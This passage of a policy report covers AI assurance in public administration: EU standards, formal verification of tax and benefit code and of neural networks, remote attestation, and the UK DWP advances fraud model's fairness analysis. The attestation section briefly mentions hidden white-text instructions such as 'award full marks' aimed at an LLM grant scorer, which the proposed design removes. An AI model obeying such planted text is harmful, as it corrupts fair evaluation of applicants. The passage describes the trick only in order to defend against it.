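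*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission's review of the standards was meaningful and noted its efforts to involve civil society. But she asked it to press the standards organisations to work more openly, and suggested several ways to do so.

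### What DNA software shows about loose standards

Critics fear that conformity assessment will lead to audit washing, in which the CE mark could make a poor AI system look safe because its provider checked it against a vague standard. There are no completed assessments under the Act to test this, but a study of forensic software offers a useful comparison.

American crime laboratories use "probabilistic genotyping" software to analyse DNA mixtures from several people. The program calculates a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means the DNA evidence is 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed to the sample as it is if they did not. One leading program, STRmix, had been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide by March 2025. Before using such a program, a laboratory has to test it and establish the conditions in which it works well enough, such as how many people's DNA a mixture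 can contain. A 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets requirements for these tests.

In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) studied five public reports of such tests, from laboratories of different sizes. They checked each report against the standard's formal requirements and found that all five could count as compliant. They then worked out what the standard was meant to achieve at each of five stages, from choosing the scope to communicating the results, and compared these aims with what the laboratories had reported.

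The reports fell short at every stage. The standard's aim was to test the whole process, including the people who use the software, but the laboratories mostly measured the software's performance. The tests should also have led to limits on the software's use where it had failed, but the laboratories avoided describing errors as failures and set none. Their reports also left out details outsiders would need to verify the results.

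Jin and colleagues traced these gaps to the wording of the standard, which left important terms undefined and treated connected parts of a test as separate tasks. It also required laboratories to "address" or "consider" certain matters, which they could do with little or no testing. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do what, the minimum amount of testing, and the steps from a result to a decision.

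The disability model could pass in the same way. The company might "consider" the model's performance for different groups, report that it was right in 80% of claims from the self-employed, and do nothing more. A better standard would require the company to set a minimum accuracy for each group in advance, and to restrict the model's use for any group where it fell short.

The consequences can be serious because judges rely on such standards. In one federal case, the court treated compliance with ASB 018 and other guidance as a reason to admit the software's results. But testing can also protect defendants when it sets clear limits. In two other cases, courts excluded results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested.

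The study has limits as evidence about the EU. Five reports cannot show how common the problem is, and a laboratory may have run tests it did not report. Jin and colleagues did not set out to show that the software gave wrong answers. Their strongest finding is that a standard can be too loose even when it is written through an open procedure. The body that wrote ASB 018 had to meet national rules on openness, balance and consensus. The Ombudsman's suggestions would make the EU's process fairer, but they would not by themselves make the standards precise.

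### The case for self-assessment

Supporters of internal control have three main replies. The first is legal liability. A provider that signs a false declaration can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, and may have to withdraw its product. These penalties should deter a company that sells to many agencies, but they are a weaker threat to an authority that builds its own model, because each member state decides to what extent public bodies can be fined, and taxpayers would pay any fine.

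The second reply is that market surveillance authorities can demand a provider's documentation and, under certain conditions, its training data and source code. Equality bodies and other organisations that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through these authorities. In principle, a company that writes a careless assessment must therefore expect an expert to read it.

New York's experience suggests caution, because the city's enforcement agency missed most of the potential problems that state auditors found in published hiring audits. European authorities will have stronger powers but need staff who can use them. The slow creation of these authorities was one reason for the delay to the Act. Regulators will also have trouble proving a breach if the standard only requires providers to consider a risk.

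The third reply is that there are too few outside assessors. If every benefits, hiring and education system needed a notified body, providers could wait months for an appointment, which would delay useful systems. Inexperienced assessors might also approve systems after a quick look at the paperwork. Outside assessment would not fix a vague standard either, since a notified body that applied ASB 018 could have passed the same five reports.

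Although the shortage is a good reason not to require full outside assessment for everything in 2027, it is a poor reason to exempt all non-biometric systems indefinitely. The Commission can extend "parts" of the notified-body procedure, so it could begin with a narrow duty, such as having outside assessors examine only the test results of models that recommend refusing or stopping a benefit. In the disability case, a single table would be enough for an assessor to ask why the company was willing to sell a model that was wrong about one in five self-employed applicants.

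## Formal verification of French tax and benefit rules and of neural networks

Formal verification needs a requirement exact enough to state mathematically, whereas a standard that requires a company to "consider" its model's errors gives an assessor little to check. Tax and benefit rules suit formal verification because much of the law already describes a calculation. Models that learn from data are harder to verify, and some of the properties the public most wants from them, such as fairness, are hard even to state exactly.

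### From a benefit formula to a counterexample

Suppose a monthly benefit, in euros, is max(0, 600 − 0.5 × income). Somebody with no earnings gets €600, and the benefit falls by 50 cents for each euro earned until it reaches zero at €1,200. To make work pay, the government requires total income (earnings plus benefit) to always rise with earnings.

That requirement becomes the specification, an exact statement of what must be true: if one person earns less than another, the first person's total income is also lower. The verifier also needs a model, a mathematical description of the program, which in this case is the formula itself.

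A proof shows that the specification holds for every permitted input. For earnings up to €1,200, total income is 600 + 0.5 × earnings, so each extra euro of earnings adds 50 cents. Above €1,200, total income equals earnings, so each extra euro adds a euro. Both formulas give the same total at €1,200, so income does not drop there.

Now suppose the government stops the benefit for anyone who earns more than €1,000. A person earning €1,000 gets a benefit of €100 and has €1,100 in total, while a person earning €1,001 gets nothing and has €1,001. A verifier searches for any two levels of earnings that break the specification and can return this pair as a counterexample. A tester who tried earnings in steps of €200 would miss the problem, because the total rises from €1,000 at earnings of €800 to €1,100 at €1,000 and €1,200 at €1,200.

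If the law contains the cut-off, the program is correct, and the counterexample shows that the law conflicts with the aim of making work pay.

A proof may also not apply to the software people use. Suppose the payment software rounds the original benefit, without the cut-off, down to whole euros. Someone earning €100 gets €550 and someone earning €101 gets €549, so both have a total income of €650. The proof that total income rises with earnings is still correct for the unrounded formula, but it doesn't hold for the software.

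### Rebuilding the French income tax program

France's tax office, the Public Finances Directorate, uses software to calculate each household's income tax from its online return. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2020) studied this software in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*. Staff write the rules in M, a language the office designed in 1990, and the 2018 rules ran to 92,000 lines. Another 35,000 lines, in the general-purpose language C, handled cases that M could not express. The office published most of the rules but kept the C code secret because it feared security problems, so outsiders could not fully reproduce a tax bill.

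The researchers first had to work out exactly what an M program does, which took more than a year. They typed invented households into the official online simulator, and the office later let them read its code on the premises. One difficulty was how M treats blank boxes. Adding a blank to 5 gives 5, but multiplying a blank by 5 gives a blank.

They then used Coq, software that checks each step of a proof, to prove that every well-formed program in a simplified version of M produces either a value or a defined error. Their account of the language therefore has no missing cases. The proof does not cover whether the 92,000 lines of rules follow the tax law.

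The researchers relied on testing for the tax calculation itself. They built Mlang, a compiler that translates the tax rules into modern code, and designed a small language to replace the secret C code. They had part of the tax office's test suite, and Mlang matched the expected results in all 476 usable cases. It also matched the old system on 1,267 cases they made by randomly changing the original ones.

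Next they used a fuzzer, a tool that generates unusual inputs and favours those that reach new parts of a program. It produced about 30,000 valid households, which they reduced to 275. These households tested parts of the calculation that the tax office's test cases had missed, and exposed bugs in Mlang but none in the official calculation.

Matching the old system is a weaker result than matching the law. If the tax office had misread an article, Mlang would reproduce the mistake. The researchers also lacked the test cases for returns that the office corrects after a tax audit.

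In 2020 the tax office officially approved Mlang as the replacement for its old compiler, and the researchers expected it to process every French return within a few years. The approval shows that the office trusted the tests enough to base its plans on them, but a plan from 2020 is not evidence that the switch is complete.

### How Catala turns a statute into code

Mlang relied on the tax office's interpretation of the law, whereas Catala, a programming language introduced by Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), starts from the legal text. Its designers wanted to prevent failures like the French military's payroll system, which left some families with a 3-cent paycheck and others with huge debts years later.

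Statutes are awkward to program because they usually begin with a general rule and add exceptions later, sometimes several pages on. Under section 121 of the US tax code, people who sell their main home pay no tax on up to $250,000 of the gain if they owned and lived in it for two of the previous five years. A later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for certain married couples, and another denies the exemption to people who used it for another sale in the past two years.

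A programmer and a lawyer translate such a text together. They list the facts it depends on, such as when each spouse lived in the home, then write the code for each paragraph beside its wording and label the exceptions. The program applies an exception if its conditions hold and the general rule otherwise. Catala can translate the program into other programming languages, so an agency could add it to an existing system.

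*CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) gives a simplified income tax that shows why this structure helps. The general rate is 20%. Households earning up to $10,000 pay 10%, and those with three or more children pay 15%.

| Income | Children | Rule that applies | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0 | General rate | $10,000 |
| $50,000 | 3 | Large household | $7,500 |
| $9,000 | 0 | Low income | $900 |
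| $9,000 | 3 | Both exceptions | Conflict |

The rules do not specify which exception takes priority for the last household. In most programming languages, a programmer would write one exception before the other, and that order would determine whether the household paid $900 or $1,350. Catala instead reports a conflict, which a lawyer has to settle.

Merigoux and colleagues proved that the most delicate step of Catala's translation, which handles exceptions, preserves the program's meaning. The proof took one person-month and about 3,500 lines in F\*, another proof-checking system. While writing it, they discovered that the theorem they had expected to prove was false, so they had to prove a different one. The proof leaves out some features of the language. The working compiler has its own version of this step, about 100 lines long, which the researchers compared with the proved version by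 reading both.

No proof covers the first step, from the legal text to Catala code. In a small study, 18 French law students with no programming experience read part of section 121 and its code, in which the researchers had planted a reversed comparison sign. After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law exactly, but only two of them had spotted the error. The researchers found this encouraging after a two-hour introduction, and the students did not know US tax law. The result still suggests that involving a lawyer is a weak safeguard unless the lawyer knows both the statute and Catala.

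### An error in the official benefits simulator

Merigoux and colleagues also translated the rules for French family benefits, which depend on how many children a family has, into Catala. The rules come from 27 articles of the Social Security Code and several executive orders, and the translation is about 1,500 lines long, including the legal text.

Their program agreed with the government's online simulator on every case they could compare. The simulator did not cover children in the custody of social services, so the researchers read its source code, which was public through a project called OpenFisca. They found that the code ignored an exception for France's overseas territories, where the income cap does not apply to families with one child. OpenFisca corrected the error after they reported it.

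The researchers noticed this error by reading somebody else's code after going through the law article by article, not through formal verification. The simulator only estimates what families should receive, so the error does not show that the benefits agency underpaid anyone. But a wrong estimate might have led a family not to apply.

### Testing every route through the housing benefit rules

Goutagny and colleagues built CUTECat to test Catala programs systematically. It runs a program on one invented household and records the conditions that determined the result. It then reverses one of those conditions and uses a solver, software that finds values satisfying a set of constraints, to find a household that would lead to a different path through the program. It repeats this until no paths remain or time runs out.

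In the simplified income tax, CUTECat might start with the household earning $50,000 with no children. If it then requires an income of $10,000 or less, it reaches the low-income exception, and if it also requires three children, it reaches the conflict. Four households are enough to cover every route, out of millions of possible combinations of income and family size.

The French housing benefit rules are far larger, at 19,655 lines including the legal text. CUTECat generated 186,390 test cases covering all their branches in under seven hours of processor time. It can find conflicting rules, situations the law fails to cover, and crashes such as division by zero.

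If a tool explores every path through a program and checks for every possible crash along the way, the result is close to a proof that the program never crashes. It is much weaker evidence that the amounts are right. For example, if a programmer typed 1% instead of 10% as the tax rate for low-income households, and the test household had no income, the tax would be zero at either rate and the test would not reveal the error.

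Someone also has to work out the right answer for each case. At five minutes per case, lawyers would need about 15,500 hours to check all 186,390. Goutagny and colleagues therefore tried to make the cases easy for lawyers to read. An agency could start with the cases that produce conflicts, then compare the results for the rest with those from its existing system and ask lawyers to examine only the cases where they differ.

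Catala is now a released software package (version 1.1.0). Its documentation, *package catala*, gives the language's purpose as deriving "faithful-by-construction" algorithms from legislative texts. Neither the release nor the housing benefit tests show that a French agency uses Catala to pay claims.

### Why neural networks are harder

A lawyer can compare a benefits program's code with the statute, but a neural network learns its calculation from data, so nobody wrote rules that explain each step. The calculation also contains many units that act as switches. A common one, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), outputs zero when z is negative and z otherwise. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of "on" and "off", a 91-digit number.

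Verifiers try to avoid examining each combination by calculating bounds, the lowest and highest values each part of the network can take. Consider a tiny network:

f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x), for x between 0 and 1

The specification is that f(x) is never above zero. As x goes from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 goes from −1 to 1, so ReLU(2x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, as does ReLU(x). Subtracting the second range from the first gives a range of [−1, 1] for f, which is too wide to prove f ≤ 0.

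But no value of x makes f equal 1. The upper bound combines the highest value of the first unit, which needs x = 1, with the lowest value of the second, which needs x = 0. The verifier can fix this by splitting the range at x = 0.5, where the first unit switches on:

- From 0 to 0.5, the first unit is off, so f(x) = −x, which lies between −0.5 and 0.
- From 0.5 to 1, both units are on, so f(x) = (2x − 1) − x = x − 1, which also lies between −0.5 and 0.

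Together the two halves prove the property. The split works because the network's output is a straight line on each half. Repeating the simple interval calculation on the second half would still give an upper bound of 0.5. Large networks can need very many splits, and a verifier that runs out of time returns "unknown". This result is neither a proof nor a counterexample, but a careless audit report could present it as "no violations found".

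### From aircraft to fairness

The best-known early example of neural network verification came in 2017, when a Stanford team led by Guy Katz introduced the verifier Reluplex and tested it on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 ReLU units and took five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. One property was that the network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. Engineers could specify the behaviour they wanted in terms of distances, angles and speeds, but it is much harder to specify what a welfare model should do.

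Developers now compare their neural network verifiers in an annual competition. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The results are more informative than a vendor's own demonstration because the organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost and teams must choose their settings before the final tests become public.

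The competition's benchmarks have ranged from the aircraft networks to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Size alone is a misleading measure of progress, because a proof about a large image classifier typically covers small changes to one picture, while the aircraft properties covered whole regions of possible encounters. A benefits agency has to treat every possible applicant properly, so it would want the second kind of proof.

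Verifiers can check the narrow fairness property from the housing benefit example by giving two copies of a network inputs that differ only in a protected characteristic, such as sex, and searching for a case where the outputs differ. Biswas and Rajan's tool Fairify (2023) did this for 25 networks. It splits the range of possible inputs into parts, much like the split at x = 0.5, and removes the units that stay off within each part.

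Formal verification is more promising for a model with 15 inputs from a claim form than for a language model that summarises a claimant's file. Before a verifier could check the language model, somebody would have to define "the summary omits nothing important" mathematically.

### Cheaper proofs for ordinary software

Proofs about ordinary software now take much less human effort because AI can write them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. For comparison, experts spent 20 person-years verifying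 seL4, the core of an operating system.

Nobody has to read all 180 million lines, which would be impossible. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it does not matter if an AI model writes nonsense, because a small proof checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again. The people relying on the result still have to trust the checker and understand what the theorem says.

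The theorems in this project were fairly narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 entry points, which are small test programs that feed data into part of a library. The proofs show that each program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, for any input under 64 MB. They assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They do not cover library code that the test programs never use, and a program could still pass if it returned wrong answers without crashing.

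RISC-V is much less common than the x86 processors in most servers. A week later, Leip (2026) announced a proof covering the whole run of an x86 program under Linux, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. The proof concerns the compiled program that the processor executes, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. This would be useful for benefits software, since compilation errors can introduce faults even when the source code is correct.

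These projects make it much more realistic to prove that a government program won't crash or leak memory. They help less with showing that it pays the right amount. Researchers can reuse the specification "never crashes" for hundreds of libraries, but each benefit needs its own specification, written with someone who knows the law. The Catala team needed four two-hour sessions with lawyers to translate about 15% of section 121, though they considered that section one of the hardest parts of the US tax code. AI can probably speed up the drafting, but a qualified person still has to decide whether the draft matches the statute.

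### Showing which program ran

A proof about one version of a program is of little use if an agency runs another. Remote attestation addresses this problem by providing evidence of which software a computer ran. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a design for public agencies that use a language model to help score research proposals:

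1. The agency loads the approved model, scoring rules and instructions into a protected area of a processor, which even the computer's operator cannot read.
2. The processor calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software, and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. An auditor checks the signature, compares the hash with the approved version and confirms that the report is new.
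4. For each proposal, the system signs a record that links the applicant's file, the model, the scoring rules, the time and the result.

An applicant who appeals could then ask the auditor whether the agency used the declared rules and left the file and score unaltered. The design also removes hidden instructions, such as "award full marks" written in white text, and records what it removed. The auditor still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever approved the original version.

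Bicakci says that attestation does not show that a score is fair or scientifically correct. If the approved model undervalues proposals from small universities, attestation will only confirm that the agency used that model. Zero-knowledge proofs could provide stronger evidence that a particular model produced a particular result, without revealing the model. But they would not show that the model's judgement was sound either, and Bicakci considers them too computationally demanding for large language models.

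The design keeps the scoring rules secret so that applicants cannot tailor their proposals to them. This is reasonable for a research competition but much harder to justify for benefits, because someone who has lost an allowance needs to know the rule to challenge it.

Attestation would be most useful alongside a proof. In the housing benefit example, suppose the company proves that nationality has no direct effect in version 5 of its model, but the city is still running version 4. The proof doesn't protect the city's claimants, and an attestation report would reveal the mismatch.

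### When nobody can write the specification

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the main difficulty has moved to choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. Their employer sells verification services, but the French work supports their argument. If the Catala team had also overlooked the exception for overseas families, they could have proved that their program matched its specification even though it calculated the wrong benefit. Keles (2026) is optimistic about the method in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* but warns that verified systems can still have bugs.

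Fairness is harder to verify because people disagree about what the specification should be. Amsterdam's Smart Check did not use nationality as an input, so it would have automatically met the specification "changing nationality alone never changes the score". Yet its first version wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones.

A stronger specification might require equal rates of wrong flags. To prove this, a verifier would need the model and a description of who applies and which applications really contain errors. The proof would no longer apply if next year's applicants were different. The city would also have to choose which rate to equalise, since fairness measures can conflict.

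"Lawful" is also hard to specify formally. Catala is meant for rules that leave little room for interpretation, such as an income cap. Whether an investigation was proportionate, or a letter gave adequate reasons, depends on the circumstances, and a court has the final say. An agency could replace "proportionate" with "investigate no more than 5% of honest applicants", but formal verification cannot determine whether 5% is the right limit, which is a legal and political decision.

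Agencies that rely on a proof should publish a plain-language version of its specification beside the formal one, as Catala places code beside the statute. A claimant's lawyer who cannot follow the proof could still notice that the specification leaves out an exception in the statute.

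## Assurance guidance and welfare fraud models in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so British departments do not have to certify an AI system or prove anything about it before using it. The government relies on older equality and data protection laws, guidance, and a private assurance market that it wants to grow. The best-documented test of this approach is a model that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances.

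### Which duties are binding

In May 2024, a government official explained in *How to assure trustworthy AI in local government*, from the London public-sector technology office LOTI, that no statute covered AI itself but councils still had to follow data protection law and the Equality Act 2010. The government named only one AI law, the EU's, in the new AI risk toolkit it published in September 2026.

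| Instrument | What a department does | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Public sector equality duty | Considers how its decisions affect people with protected characteristics, such as age or race | Yes, by law |
| Data protection impact assessment | Assesses the risks to people before high-risk use of personal data | Yes, by law, but publication is optional |
| Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Publishes a description of each relevant tool | Yes for central government, as a matter of policy |
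| AI Risk Management Toolkit | Lists, scores and treats risks | No |
| Outside assurance | Hires a firm to test or audit the system | No |

The equality duty can require testing for bias. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty, partly because the force had never checked whether its face recognition software was biased by race or sex. But the duty sets no maximum gap between groups, so a department can find a large disparity, consider it and continue using the system.

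The main recent change in the law is that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make more kinds of significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. Most of the Act's data protection provisions took effect in February 2026. Organisations must still tell people about these decisions, let them contest the outcome and provide human review on request.

### The transparency records

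The government first published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021. Departments must publish a record for a tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with people directly, unless an exemption applies. The record names the responsible team and any supplier. It also covers the tool's purpose, the process it replaced, human review, appeals, the model, its data and its risks.

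Departments were slow to comply. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, counted 33 records in 2025 and 125 in March 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* (2026). Only 11 mentioned fraud. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs the scheme, admitted that some expected records were missing.

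The government replied in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* in May that there were now over 130 records, and that DSIT had met its target of covering all identified tools by the end of 2025. Both accounts can be right, because the target covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025 and excluded arm's-length bodies. DSIT now asks departments about new tools twice a year, but still depends on them to report their own.

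A record can also reveal very little. In *Universal Credit Advances Model*, its record for the advances model, DWP withheld 17 answers under a freedom of information exemption for law enforcement, including how often it uses the model and how complete the training data is. Secrecy is reasonable for the model's inputs, which fraudsters could learn to manipulate, but it is harder to see how knowing the quantity of training data would help them. Under "risks and mitigations", DWP named no risks and repeated its conclusion that there were "minimal concerns" about unfair treatment.

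### The 2026 risk toolkit

The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) is meant as a starting point for project teams. It has nine risk categories: financial, legal, transparency, fairness, accountability, contestability and redress, technical robustness, security, and harm to people or the environment. A team lists what could go wrong in each, scores the likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, and multiplies the two scores. The team compares the result with the department's "risk appetite", meaning how much risk its leaders will accept. It then avoids, limits or accepts the risk, or transfers it to somebody else, and repeats the exercise as the system changes.

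The impact scores can understate harm to claimants. On the scale in the web version, CDDO's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, a cost to a citizen of under £1,000 is negligible (1), while a delay of more than 24 hours is catastrophic (5). The average Universal Credit advance is about £570. If a team thinks there is a 30% chance that the system will wrongly refuse some advances, the likelihood score is 3. The overall risk score is then 3 if the team considers the money and 15 if it considers the weeks a claimant may have to wait for a first payment. Teams may use the highest score or a weighted average, so a team that gave most weight to cost could rate the wrongful refusal of money someone needs for food as a minor risk.

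The scale for contestability is odder because it treats outsiders' ability to contest an AI decision as a risk. A department with no appetite for this risk would reject any project that allowed such challenges. But the ability to contest decisions protects claimants, and a department could reduce the "risk" by making challenges harder.

### How DWP checks requests for advances

New Universal Credit claimants usually wait five weeks for their first payment. They can ask for an advance, which they repay from later payments. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion.

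The model, trained on the outcomes of past requests, estimates the probability that a new one is fraudulent. If it rates a request as high risk, a caseworker reviews the available information before any payment is made, then approves or declines the advance. A refusal does not end the Universal Credit claim, and the person can ask for another advance.

DWP has taken a sensible precaution against caseworkers deferring to the model. It mixes high-risk requests with a control group and does not tell caseworkers the score or whether the model referred the case.

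DWP calculates that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraudulent requests as random selection. It describes the comparison sample as combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". This presumably means that DWP sampled the same percentage of each group, because if each group had made up half the sample, the model could be at most twice as effective. DWP has not published the underlying rates. If 5% of all requests were fraudulent, about 15% of the model's referrals would be fraudulent and 85% would concern honest people.

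The savings are small. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter from the department's most senior civil servant, put them at under £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. DWP estimated total fraud on advances at £20–85 million in 2021–22 and £0–60 million in 2024–25. If the true figure did fall substantially, other controls, such as identity checks, probably caused most of the fall. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reported that DWP did not clarify whether the savings exceeded the cost of the model.

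### What the fairness analysis found

DWP published its fairness analysis for April 2024 to March 2025 as DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). For each group, analysts calculated how likely the model was to refer a request, and how likely a caseworker was to refuse it after a referral. They then divided each figure by the figure for a comparison group:

| Group | Comparison group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood of refusal after referral |
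|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

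The high figure of 49.24 is for people over 66, who made up only 0.1% of the data. Universal Credit is mainly for people below pension age, so this group qualifies only in special cases, such as through a younger partner. The result for people aged 55–65 is more important. The model referred them nearly three times as often as people aged 35–44, and those referrals were much less likely to end in a refusal.

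DWP considers the outcome "good" if both figures for a group are above 1 or both are below it. This test is too easy to pass. If the model refers 100 of every 10,000 single claimants and caseworkers refuse 15 of those referred, then on DWP's figures the model would refer 83 of every 10,000 couples and caseworkers would refuse only 3. The model is much worse at judging couples, yet DWP counted this result as a sign that it was working effectively.

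For nationality, the second figure is almost equal, so referrals were about as accurate for both groups. But equally accurate flags can still affect a much larger share of honest people in one group, as Amsterdam's Smart Check showed. If the model referred 100 of every 10,000 UK nationals and caseworkers refused 15 of them, it would refer 227 of every 10,000 non-UK nationals and caseworkers would refuse about 33. That would leave 85 UK nationals and about 194 non-UK nationals who go through a check and then get their money.

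DWP stated that nationality is not a protected characteristic, which is misleading because section 9 of the Equality Act defines race to include nationality. Whether the disparity amounts to unlawful discrimination depends on the reasons for it and whether DWP can justify them, but the equality duty requires DWP to take it seriously either way.

Age was the only protected characteristic that DWP measured directly. Claimants can answer optional questions about other characteristics, but fewer than 70% of those the model referred had done so, which DWP considered too few for a reliable result. The analysis therefore has no figures for sex, ethnicity or disability.

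It also treats every refusal as a correct referral. Some people may lose an advance because they cannot produce a document quickly enough. If caseworkers wrongly refused non-UK nationals more often, the model would appear more accurate for that group than it was. DWP could check this by having a second team re-examine a sample of refusals.

### How the analysis became public

Outsiders spent years trying to get these figures. *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*, by the legal charity Public Law Project, describes a National Audit Office report of July 2022 as the first confirmation that DWP used machine learning to detect Universal Credit fraud. The National Audit Office warned that such tools could unfairly target some claimants. DWP later mentioned a fairness analysis in an annual report but did not publish the results, according to Public Law Project's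 *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*.

In late 2024 the charity obtained an 11-page analysis through a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the analysis showed "statistically significant" disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Accounts Committee then found that DWP had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that DWP promised to publish its analysis of bias. The July 2025 assessment followed.

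In that assessment, DWP promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. On 10 July 2026, it wrote to the committee again about the model's performance, in the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*.

Neil Couling, the DWP director general responsible for tackling fraud, gave the fullest defence of the model in evidence recorded in the Public Accounts Committee's *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2025). He argued that fraudsters hide among people with protected characteristics, for example by claiming to be disabled to get more money, so a good model will refer more people from those groups. He therefore renamed the fairness assessment an "effectiveness" assessment.

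The argument is sound in principle, but DWP's figures don't fit his example. The model referred people much less often if they reported an illness. Couling attributed the extra referrals of older people to couples in which only one partner is a pensioner. This may explain the result for people over 66 and the poor accuracy for couples. It is a weaker explanation for people aged 45 to 65, because the model referred couples less often than single claimants overall.

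Couling also said that the model helps to stop people abroad from claiming, and that it over-refers because some people from other countries live in the UK and are entitled to claim. The Independent Monitoring Authority, a watchdog for EU citizens' rights, looked into the same disparity. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it accepted DWP's assurance that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor in the model, and took no further action.

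That assurance is not enough because other inputs can carry the same information, as with Smart Check. The watchdog saw classified material that may have resolved this point, but it published no referral rate for EU citizens, so outsiders cannot check its conclusion that this group faces no increased risk.

### Does a human decision remove the disparity?

DWP calls human review the "ultimate safeguard". Caseworkers reduce the harm by approving many requests that the model would have stopped. But they see a request only after the model has selected it, so they cannot prevent non-UK nationals from facing this check more than twice as often as UK nationals.

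Review does not necessarily make the final results more equal, either. Suppose the model refers 100 honest UK nationals and 230 honest non-UK nationals from equal numbers of requests, and caseworkers wrongly refuse 10% of each group. Ten UK nationals and 23 non-UK nationals lose their advances, which is the same ratio of 2.3 as in the referrals. To close the gap, caseworkers would have to be more accurate with non-UK nationals, and DWP has not shown that they are.

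Novara Media's *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit Claims* describes several internal analyses conducted since at least July 2023. Each found that the algorithm and the human checks together were more likely to incorrectly flag people from some groups than from others. This is stronger evidence than a test of the model alone, because it covers the human checks that were supposed to correct the model's errors.

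The check also delays payment. For people whose advances a caseworker approved, the median delay was one day, but DWP gives no figure for the slowest cases. Sarah Olney, a member of the committee, pointed out that claimants may have to supply extra evidence. Sir Peter Schofield replied that this depended on the case and that most checks took no more than a day.

DWP also cites human review when asked about its use of AI. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims its models had referred for investigation, what proportion DWP had upheld, and the rates by protected characteristic. The minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. That may be accurate if a caseworker's check does not count as an investigation, but the MP received none of the rates.

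These questions could soon affect many more people. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), DWP is testing a model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Staff and contractors examined 900,000 cases in one year under the existing review programme, and Couling told the committee that about 28% of reviews found errors. If the new model has similar disparities, honest claimants in some groups will face many more of the reviews that find nothing.

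### The plan for independent assurers

In September 2025, DSIT published a plan to expand the market for third-party AI assurance. Buyers have trouble telling good assurers from bad ones, so DSIT proposed to bring together experts to write a voluntary code of ethics, as a first step towards professional certification. It also planned a framework of the skills assurers need, guidelines on the information developers should give them, and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

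The plan addresses weaknesses seen elsewhere. New York's hiring law showed what can happen when nobody approves auditors, and Barcelona Activa's auditor could not examine the search platform's ranking method. But a voluntary code will not help an assurer who cannot get access to a system. The 2026 toolkit suggests independent testing as one way to reduce risk, but the department decides whether to use it.

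DWP would be a useful first customer. An assurer with security clearance could examine the withheld training data, re-check a sample of refusals and publish the results by group without revealing the model's inputs. DWP already shows confidential material to MPs and the citizens' rights watchdog, so secrecy is a weak reason to stop a specialist from testing the model.

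## Australia's rules after the Robodebt scheme

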